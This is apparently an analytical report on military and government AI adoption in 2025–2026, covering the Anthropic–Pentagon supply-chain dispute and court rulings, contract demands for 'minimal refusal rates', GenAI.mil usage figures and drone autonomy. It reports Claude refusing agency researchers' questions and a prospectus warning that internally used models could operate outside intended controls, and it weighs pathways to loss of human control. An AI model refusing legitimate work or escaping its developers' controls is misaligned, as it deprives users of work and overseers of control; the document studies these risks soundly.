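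It was less clear how the military would test the models. Shanahan, the first chief of the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials should have said more plainly that they would work with the four companies to understand their testing. He said his own office had discussed test methods without revealing anything sensitive.

A contract's ceiling is a poor guide to its importance. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that OpenAI also won a $3.5 million contract with the command, which conducts military operations on computer networks. That is a 57th of the July ceiling, but a mistake in a cyber operation could do more damage than a mistake in a year of administrative drafting. Poulson also complains that public transparency is deteriorating for "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract that avoids many of the usual procurement rules.

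### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerns the fifth and sixth questions. The military began using Claude in connection with various operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War. In January 2026 the department asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

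Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but it did not refuse military work in general. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that the company supported lawful foreign intelligence missions. The second exception would have kept Claude out of weapons at level 5 of the authority scale, where nobody reviews individual attacks, but allowed its use at lower levels.

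The Pentagon held that the law already limits what it may do and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Thayer (2026) defends this position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical AI that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain whether the system will work when they need it.

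Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has described Anthropic's restrictions as broader. He told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a partisan site. A company's standard terms can be stricter than those it offers one government in negotiation, so this account and the narrower one could both be accurate, and the full negotiating record would show whether they are.

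### The designation and the two court cases

After talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further than changing supplier. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three measures they took on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its contracts, and officials had normally reserved it for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

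Hegseth relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: for the Pentagon |
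| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic, with a permanent injunction | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | The court's order blocks this designation | The designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may choose another supplier. In March, Judge Rita Lin wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that it could. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* shows that the question in California was whether the government broke the law when it went further. In August she ruled that it had, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. She also called the administrative record behind the measures "slim".

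The judges in Washington gave more weight to military need from the start. In April they contrasted a contained financial risk to one company with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within his authority (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

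The majority in the September ruling did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm, because the law behind this designation covers interference by "any person". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during fighting. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law also requires malicious intent.

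The government had dropped one of its stronger claims, that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

That concession helps to answer the sixth question. If Anthropic could not alter the deployed model, it could not stop an operation already under way. Its influence came earlier, through the contract terms it was willing to sign and the way it trained the model. The Pentagon removed that influence, which is a smaller change than removing a supplier that monitors each use and can halt it.

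According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also accepted that the Pentagon had skipped a required procedure before imposing the exclusion, but treated the error as harmless. The majority found no link to Anthropic's public advocacy and attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal of a contract term. The two courts therefore gave different accounts of the government's motive from largely the same facts. In weighing the civilian and military pathways, the Washington court's account would be somewhat stronger evidence of a military demand for fewer limits, while the California court's account is more about political punishment.

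Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider the Anthropic ruling, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argue that Hegseth announced his decision four days before the formal determination and found his reasons afterwards. They also warn that no developer can promise safeguards if the Pentagon may blacklist it for a safeguard the Pentagon dislikes, and that excluding a leading American developer could weaken the United States in its competition with China.

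Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the remaining designation as active until the court does so. That designation covers their work for the Pentagon, whereas the original ban covered all their business with Anthropic.

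### Moving classified work to other suppliers

In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks. The number of companies answers the fourth question and shows that the Pentagon was dividing its business among suppliers. Readers can't tell from it how much money was committed, which uses are permitted or what right a supplier has to refuse. Some of the eight may not supply models, because a classified system also needs computing power and somebody to run it.

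Michael has said it was a mistake for the military to rely on a single model, whoever made it. On 10 September he told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic's models, including all the work on Maven, the military's data and targeting platform (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The rest was due to move by the end of the month. He said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

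The official responsible for the move gave the 90% figure without specifying whether it counts systems, users or tasks. If it counts systems, the remaining 10% could include those hardest to change. In November, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael answered that it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses.

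The Pentagon's move away from Claude took a little over six months from the formal designation to the 90% figure. Part of that period fell during a war with Iran, in which the military reportedly kept using Claude after the talks collapsed. The switch is decent evidence that the Pentagon's dependence on any single model was still reversible in 2026. But the work went to other AI models rather than back to people, so the switch doesn't show whether the military could manage without AI.

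Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less vulnerable to a faulty model, but it also gives each developer less power to insist on a limit. A sole supplier that objects to a use can cause a real delay. If eight companies compete for the same classified work, an objection from one mostly sends the work to the other seven. Commercial competition therefore creates some of the pressure on developers that the arms-race account attributes to rivalry between states.

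### The contract records published in September 2026

Most of the public argument took place before anyone outside the companies and the government could read the contracts. In September 2026 The Intercept, a news site, published findings from more than 400 pages of records it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The records include the July 2025 agreements and later amendments, many heavily redacted.

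The permitted purposes are broad. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications range from logistics to warfighting and automated decision-making. This wording could cover level 1 drafting or level 5 action, so it is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted to explore, not of what it has delegated.

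All four agreements also provide for the military and the company to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher on AI in warfare at Cambridge, told Biddle that the terms have engineers working in lockstep with the department. A company whose engineers work closely with the military may know a good deal about how its model is used but have no right to object, so it is too simple to say that suppliers lost their oversight.

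The developers also agreed to forecast risks from their next generation of models, according to passages reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal*. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that frontier developers can forecast as well as the contracts imply. If she is right, the military depends on its suppliers for warnings they are poorly placed to give. Either way, a supplier has a commercial reason to understate the risks of its next product.

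The most disputed passage concerns how often a model may refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an amended OpenAI contract among the released records calls for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the parties agreed to it.

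Several facts count against that account. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing in the release is labelled a draft. A separate record, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that they agreed that day to an expanded version with the same number. The government's lawyer at first confirmed that the released document was the signed one, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. None of this rules out a clerical mistake, since a government office that released the wrong version would have left much the same evidence.

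Whoever is right, the Pentagon did want a model that rarely refuses, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording. If the proposal predates the 6 February signature, it came at least three weeks before the break with Anthropic. The demand for fewer limits would then have been a general policy and not only part of a quarrel with one company.

A low refusal rate is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose staff send a model 1,000 requests a day and it refuses 20. If 18 of those come from bomb-disposal officers asking about explosives, the military has a good reason to want fewer refusals. The other two might be requests that a careful person would also decline. Lowering the rate from 2% to 0.2% removes 18 refusals, but the rate alone does not show whether the model still refuses those two requests.

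### The limits that OpenAI says it kept

Hours after Trump's order against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement reflected two of the company's principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI also said it had built safeguards to make its models behave as they should.

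These sound like the two exceptions that Anthropic sought, but the second is probably weaker. An officer can be responsible for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, just as a manager is responsible for a payments agent that nobody reviews. Requiring human responsibility therefore still allows level 5, while requiring human approval of each attack would rule it out.

If the Pentagon insists on all lawful uses, a supplier can probably keep only limits that mostly repeat the law. A ban on surveillance that is already illegal adds no restriction, and it may disappear if Congress or the courts change the rules. A clause that fixed the limits to the law as it stood at signing would be stronger, because the government could not loosen it by itself.

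The public can confirm that Altman made the claims but cannot fully check whether they are true. The Intercept has one contract that reflects OpenAI's classified deployment, but redactions and the dispute over drafts make it hard to tell from the released records what the final terms were. In September it was still waiting for equivalent documents from the other contractors, so any limits that Google or xAI may have kept are harder still to check. Even a complete contract would show only what the parties promised. To check whether they kept those promises, an independent reviewer would need records of what the military asked the model to do, including the requests the model refused.

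### Contract value and company revenue

Many commentators compare contract values with revenue to judge how closely a developer is tied to the military. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus provides the revenue figures for this comparison. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. For the third quarter of 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion.

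The table spreads the $200 million ceiling evenly over two years. The resulting annual figures are upper limits, because the sum committed is unknown and the Pentagon turned against the company about eight months after the award. The 2024 row is only for scale, since the contract did not exist yet.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Contract ceiling for the same length of time | Ceiling as a share of revenue |
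|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $100 million | 26% |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $100 million | 2.2% |
| January to September 2026 | about $33.1 billion | $75 million | 0.2% |

Dividing the whole $200 million by revenue for 2025 gives 4.4%, twice the correct share. Using revenue from 2024, the last full year before the award, would also overstate the share, making the contract look like a quarter of the business. The share falls from 26% to 0.2% because the company grew while the contract stayed the same size in every row. The fall does not reflect how much the military used Claude.

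The calculation measures commercial dependence. A company can more easily turn down a customer who provides at most 2% of its revenue than one who provides 26%, and Anthropic did turn down the Pentagon's terms. For any developer with annual revenue above $10 billion, a contract of this size makes up less than 1% of the total.

The share still understates the government's power over a supplier. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections. If customers who provide 5% of Anthropic's revenue also held defence contracts and all of them left, it would lose $2.2 billion a year at the 2026 rate of about $44 billion, or 22 times the yearly ceiling of the disputed contract.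 The original ban on all business with defence contractors would have threatened losses of this kind. The designation still in force is narrower, but cautious customers may leave before getting legal advice on the difference.

Share of revenue is no guide to hazard. If a model ranked 1,000 targets a day at ten cents each, the bill would be $36,500 a year, a negligible sum for any frontier developer. A contract to summarise personnel files could easily cost a thousand times as much. Some hazards bring in no revenue because they are developer-internal and involve no customer. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that its own models write much of its code and carry out some of its safety research, and that misbehaviour there could leave models operating outside its intended controls.

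### Which pathway the contracts favour

The small sums and the purchase of general-purpose products are both weak evidence about which pathway is more dangerous, with likelihood ratios close to 1. Armed forces could begin with cheap prototypes even if they were the greater danger, and the Pentagon would still buy some AI even if companies were the greater danger. A military would also sensibly buy general-purpose products under either pathway once companies had shown that they worked.

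The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses is better evidence for the arms-race pathway. The arms-race account predicts that a military will resist outside limits on the decisions it may automate, and the Pentagon gave up the main model it used for classified work rather than accept a limit on fully autonomous weapons. Suppose the probability of such a refusal is 0.4 if the civilian pathway is dominant and 0.6 if the arms-race pathway is. The likelihood ratio is then 0.67, which lowers the probability that the civilian pathway is dominant from 50% to 40%.

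A sceptic could reasonably put the two probabilities closer together. Governments dislike letting suppliers decide how they use equipment, whether or not they plan to automate anything. The Pentagon's lawyers also worried about a model that fails to follow instructions, which is a small failure of control. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.55, the ratio is 0.91 and the civilian pathway falls only to 48%. This one ratio should cover the "minimal refusal" wording, the designation and Anthropic's loss of say over uses, because they follow from a single policy.

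Removing a supplier's veto also leaves people in charge, namely officers and elected officials. It becomes a step towards loss of control if they later let the AI act alone and nobody else can object. A clause that let a model attack targets or launch cyber operations without case-by-case review would be far stronger evidence for the arms-race pathway than any permission for "all lawful uses", but the government would also be most likely to redact that kind of clause.

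## How to interpret the growth of government AI platforms

A contract sets out what a government may do with AI. A government AI platform, a central service that gives public employees access to commercial models, also produces figures on how many employees use it. The US Department of Defense opened its platform, GenAI.mil, on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini for more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

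In a simple tally, all of these users would count as military adopters of AI, although most of their known work is ordinary office work.

### What the user counts measure

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said "maybe 80,000" people were using AI across the whole department before the GenAI.mil rollout. GenAI.mil started from zero and had 1.1 million users within about two months. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes growth from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million daily users six months later, but those two figures measure different things, and neither counts daily users of GenAI.mil.

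Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). On 23 June, Stanley's office, CDAO (2026), reported that 1.6 million people had used the platform at least once since it opened. If both statements were true, about 94% of the people who had ever used GenAI.mil would have been using it daily.

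The number of prompts also makes 1.5 million daily users unlikely. CDAO put the total for the first six months at "tens of millions", so presumably below 100 million. If each user sent one prompt a day, that would average at most about 700,000 users a day over the roughly 140 weekdays since launch. With 50 million prompts and five prompts per user per day, the average would be about 71,000. Use may have been much heavier in June than in December, so these averages cannot rule out a single day with 1.5 million users. But Michael most likely gave the number of users to date.

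The number of users to date can only rise, and someone who logged in once in December adds as much to it as someone who uses the platform every morning. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and use AI in their work immediately. The early growth may therefore reflect compliance with that order as much as the platform's usefulness.

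The spring figures in the table come from DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* and SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. The summer figures come from Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) and ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | About 80,000 | Users of any AI in the department | MeriTalk |
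| Early February 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| April | 1.2 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| About May | 1.3 million | Probably users to date | SOAA |
| June | 1.5 million | Described as daily users; more probably users to date | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | 1.6 million | Users to date | CDAO |
| 30 June | 1.7 million | Probably users to date | Edwards |
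| 31 August | 1.7 million | Unique users to date | ExecutiveGov |
| 23 September | About 2 million | Users in one week | MeriTalk |

The September figure is unusual. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the figure as "more than" 2 million, while MeriTalk gives it as "up to" 2 million. Either way, a weekly count cannot exceed the number of users to date, so the total must have risen by about 300,000 in a little over three weeks, after staying near 1.7 million for two months. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could explain the increase, as could a change in counting, for example if the Pentagon now counts someone who opens both Gemini and Grok as two users. If the figure is accurate, it is much better evidence of regular use than the earlier figures.

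Officials have put the workforce at both 3 million and 3.5 million, so the platform's 1.7 million users could be 57% or 49% of it. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform in February as "used by 3 million" people, but that was the number of people allowed to use it.

### 103,000 agents and 11 sessions each

In March 2026 the platform gained Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build an agent by describing a task in ordinary language. By mid-April, less than five weeks later, staff had built over 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A session is one use of one agent by one person, so each agent was used about 11 times on average.

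Many of the agents were new, so an average of 11 uses each need not mean a short trial. If staff built them at a steady pace, the average agent had existed for about two and a half weeks, and 11 sessions would be nearly one per working day. The weekly figure is a better guide to regular use. The Pentagon reported about 180,000 sessions a week in April, fewer than two per agent.

The two session figures are hard to reconcile. 1.1 million sessions in five weeks averages 220,000 a week, above the 180,000 that the Pentagon called its current rate. The number of agents was rising throughout, so weekly sessions should have been rising too. Perhaps people tried the tool in its first weeks and then used it less, or the Pentagon counted the two figures differently.

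An average also doesn't show how unevenly people use the agents. According to Breaking Defense, a popular agent may have thousands of sessions a week, while a niche one may have only one session ever. If 50 popular agents each had 2,000 sessions a week, they would account for 100,000 of the 180,000 weekly sessions, and the other agents would average less than one session a week. Staff may not have built all of the popular agents, since the tool came with several ready-made ones, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*.

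By April GenAI.mil had reached 1.2 million users. Even if every weekly agent session belonged to a different person, only 15% of users used an agent in a given week. The count of 103,000 agents is therefore weak evidence that anyone's work depends on them, as are the agent counts from companies in the United Arab Emirates. Later counts are vaguer. CDAO spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of agents on 23 June, and a week later Stanley said more than 100,000.

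### What users reported

The launch notice for Agent Designer said that all 3 million personnel could now create their own assistants. Permission to build an agent does not give them the time or training to do it. When GenAI.mil opened, a senior enlisted leader told DefenseScoop that it had appeared in an email with no training, and he decided not to use it for the time being. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that people in one Army office wondered whether the pop-up announcing the platform was a hacking attempt.

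A user who reviewed GenAI.mil again a few months later found that the developers had listened to feedback and added features, but the platform still often required workarounds that slowed people down (DefenseScoop). By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, or about 3% of the users to date, and there was a waiting list.

These complaints come from a handful of people, so they cannot show how common the problems were. The official success stories are also anecdotes. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the Pentagon's research directorate, said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains. He compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with word processors. The Next Web pointed out that the Pentagon had not published error rates either.

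### Office work and its authority levels

Michael described GenAI.mil in June as a tool for the average employee rather than "the warfighters in Central Command". His examples were job descriptions and annual reports to Congress. Other documented uses include travel forms, summaries of lessons learned from an operation, and analysis of financial data. Google Cloud presented Agent Designer as a way to automate repetitive administrative tasks in unclassified work. Nearly all of these uses are drafting, at level 1 of the authority scale.

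A draft stays at level 1 only if somebody reads it properly. Michael said that a report that used to take 200 staff hours could now take five hours. If the report has 60 pages, that leaves five minutes a page for loading the sources, drafting and checking. That may be plenty for a page of routine tables, but it is very little for a page of claims that someone has to trace to their sources.

Staff cuts make the question of recovery more pressing. Glassman said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a programme that paid employees to resign. When a smaller team then had to produce a report for Congress, he told them to do their best with GenAI.mil. They told him it was their best report in five years. They may well be right, but an office that has lost the people who used to write the report can still reject a bad draft even if it can no longer write a good one. This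 is how dependence would begin on the civilian pathway.

A few uses reach level 2. The Army built a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, and the recruiters act on the advice (MeriTalk). Evidence of levels 3 to 5 is scarce. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI mil for Standards Research* (2026) describes a "Smart Procurement" agent, but presents it as something staff might build.

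Two plans could change this. The Pentagon is testing agents that do some of the paperwork for approving new software, and Stanley has said that AI could take over many compliance tasks. This work is still drafting, but if an agent also decided which software passed, it would control what runs on the department's networks, possibly including other AI. Stanley also wants to bring GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, where the tasks could include intelligence and operational planning. Future user counts should therefore be split by network, or a move into more dangerous work would look like ordinary growth.

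### Civil governments

Civil agencies have similar platforms. The US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, launched USAi in August 2025 so that agencies could try models from several developers. A count of its users would have the same weaknesses as the count for GenAI.mil. Programmes that use software to help decide who receives public money are more informative, even if they involve far fewer officials.

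In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, started a trial called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments, such as some nerve-stimulation implants, qualify for coverage. Only a licensed clinician can refuse coverage, so the AI is at level 2 for refusals. If software alone approved straightforward requests, it would be at level 5 for those approvals.

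The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to recommend refusal and to keep the clinician's review short. A low rate of disagreement between clinicians and the software would therefore be hard to interpret. The share of refusals overturned when patients or doctors appeal would be a better check, because the people deciding the appeals do not share in the savings.

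A system can have two authority levels at once, as a case from Denmark shows. Amnesty International reported in November 2024 that the Danish agency that pays pensions, child benefits and housing support used up to 60 algorithmic models to pick out people to investigate for fraud. Officials then examine the case, so the software is at level 2 for the decision to stop a payment. It is closer to level 5 for the choice of whom to investigate, because it makes that choice before an official has looked at the person's circumstances. Many such models are older statistical tools, so they are weak evidence of a change since 2024.

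Albania has announced the most ambitious delegation of the three. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an AI assistant from the government's web portal, as minister for public procurement, and said that decisions on tenders would gradually pass to it. An AI that awarded contracts without an official's agreement would be spending public money at level 5, and a signed contract can be expensive to undo. But the announcement is only evidence of what the government wanted people to believe. To find out what Albania has delegated, a researcher would need to know which tenders were awarded, which official signed each one and how often officials rejected Diella's choice.

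### Sorting by decision instead of employer

GenAI.mil does not fit neatly into either pathway as defined, because a defence ministry is not a civil institution, but writing a job description there involves no military authority. Office work in a defence ministry is best treated as civilian-style delegation inside a military institution, since the work and the reasons for automating it are much the same as in a large company. The following rule gives that result and also covers harder cases.

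1. Identify the decision that the AI's output feeds into, and ignore who employs the user.
2. Count the use as military if the decision is about using force, directing forces against an adversary or attacking its networks.
3. Count it as civilian-style if civil organisations routinely make the same kind of decision, such as whom to hire or what to buy.
4. If the record does not identify the decision, enter "unclear".
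5. Record the authority level and the officials' reason for automating separately.

Under the rule, a private contractor's analyst who ranks targets for an army counts as military, and so does a civilian cyber agency that lets AI strike back at a foreign network. The table applies the rule to eleven uses that officials or suppliers have described. Some of these are intended uses, and some of the Army's tools may run on platforms other than GenAI.mil.

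| Use in the US military | Authority level | Decision it feeds into | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job descriptions | 1 | Whom to hire | Civilian-style |
| Reports to Congress | 1 | What to tell the legislature | Civilian-style |
| Contracting documents | 1 | What to buy | Civilian-style |
| Travel forms | 1 | What expenses to pay | Civilian-style |
| Analysis of financial data | 1 or 2 | How to spend a budget | Civilian-style |
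| Advice on recruits' waivers | 2 | Whom to admit | Civilian-style |
| Incident reports for the football World Cup | 1 | How to respond to an event | Civilian-style |
| Estimates of what an operation requires | 1 | How to carry out the operation | Military |
| Lessons-learned reports | 1 | Training or the next operation | Unclear |
| Memos based on images | 1 | Unknown | Unclear |
| A cyber task cut from 100 hours to 15 | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |

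All eleven uses in the table are military when sorted by employer, but when sorted by decision, seven are civilian-style, one is military and three are unclear. Even if all three unclear uses were military, civilian-style uses would outnumber military ones seven to four. The table counts kinds of use, so it doesn't directly show how many people do each kind. But if 90% of the platform's 1.7 million users did only civilian-style work, the other 170,000 would be the evidence of military delegation, and most of them would be asking for drafts.

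Logistics is the hardest category to classify, because the same agent could order tyres for a base, as a haulage company would, and choose which brigade gets the last artillery shells. In a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom, reported by MeriTalk, an AI system combines maintenance, supply and deployment records to predict which units will struggle over the next 60 days. Each record is ordinary administration, but the prediction would be valuable to an enemy, and a commander could use it to plan an attack. The use should count as military once a commander relies on it that way.

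A ministry that automates its travel forms because it fears a rival has not given AI any authority over its forces, so this use counts as civilian. One could object that this classification hides the influence of rivalry. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in CDAO, described AI adoption as a "race" and warned that adversaries could overtake the United States, according to Breaking Defense. Fear of China may indeed be why the Pentagon gave everyone a chatbot so quickly. For this reason, the fifth step is to record the motive.

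The sorting changes the likelihood ratio as well as the tally. Suppose someone treats 1.7 million users as rapid military adoption and gives it a probability of 0.6 if the civilian pathway is dominant and 0.8 if the arms-race pathway is. The ratio of 0.75 would lower the probability that the civilian pathway is dominant from 50% to 43%. After sorting, the observation is that leaders of a large organisation told office staff to use AI, and the staff use commercial products to write drafts. A probability of 0.8 under both pathways seems fair, so the civilian pathway stays at 50%.

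The civil cases slightly favour the civilian pathway, because Medicare ties payment to savings, which is the kind of cost pressure we would expect on that pathway. If the probability of seeing these cases is 0.5 under the civilian pathway and 0.4 under the military one, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and the probability of the civilian pathway rises from 50% to 56%. But the three programmes were chosen because they are striking, so they are a poor sample of what governments do. With 0.45 and 0.42 to allow for this, the probability rises only to 52%. The evidence would be much stronger if Medicare stopped requiring clinicians to review refusals because the reviews cost more than the mistakes they caught.

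## How to judge the autonomy given to AI in military operations

The record of AI use in military operations is much smaller than in office work, and discussions of it often conflate three uses of AI. A weapon can have narrow autonomy, like a drone that steers itself to a target. Software can support targeting decisions by finding possible targets and suggesting how to attack them. General-purpose agents, which handle many kinds of task, can take on parts of command or cyber operations.

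The arms-race pathway requires AI to take over decisions about when, where and how hard to fight. General-purpose agents could do that, and so could targeting software if officers stopped checking its proposals. Self-steering weapons alone could not. A drone that guides itself over the last 500 metres controls its own flight for perhaps 20 seconds. Even an army with a million such drones would have delegated only the aiming, because people would still decide whether to launch each one.

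Drones are more dangerous when they pick their own targets, because they could kill many of the wrong people. But as long as officers decide when to launch the drones, they can stop launching them. This would change if an AI agent made that decision too, or if two armies' systems began to respond to each other's attacks automatically, as in a flash war. Researchers should therefore ask who or what decides to launch the drones.

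They also need to know whether a system is planned, under test or fielded (used by units in real operations). Officials often blur the three in announcements. Only a fielded system is evidence of what an army has delegated, because a plan shows just what the army wants.

### Drone autonomy in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A pilot often loses the video feed near the target, where the drone flies low and the jammers are close. Some drones now carry software that takes over for the last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it even if the link fails.

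The attack itself is at level 3 of the authority scale, because a person authorises a particular target. Nobody reviews the steering, but that is also true of a homing missile. The software can still go wrong, for example by switching to a different vehicle, and without a radio link the pilot cannot call the drone back.

Another remedy for jamming is a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries a signal that jammers can't reach. Both armies use such drones, and the pilot stays in control until impact. Cables limit range and can snag, so they don't replace autonomy everywhere. Jamming is probably the strongest battlefield pressure towards autonomy, but cables show that autonomy isn't the only way to counter it.

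Evidence of drones that choose their own targets is weaker. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out attacks on a small scale without an operator. That would be level 5 in combat, but manufacturers have a reason to make such claims, and wreckage may not show whether the drone or its pilot chose the target.

The use of AI to guide drones over the last few hundred metres to a target is little evidence of whether the civilian or military pathway is dominant. A country under invasion would want drones that hit more often in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 no matter how many it buys.

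### Directive 3000.09

Under the January 2023 text of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Most of Ukraine's self-steering drones would be semi-autonomous under this definition.

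An operator can exercise judgement well before the attack. Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack any enemy radar inside a marked area between two and four in the morning. The officer has judged the place, the time and the kind of target, but nobody approves the individual strike. This is level 5, and it could comply with the directive.

The best-known American rule on military autonomy, the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, and it hardly affects software that only proposes targets, because such software does not engage them. It therefore mostly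 covers the kind of autonomy that matters least for the arms-race pathway.

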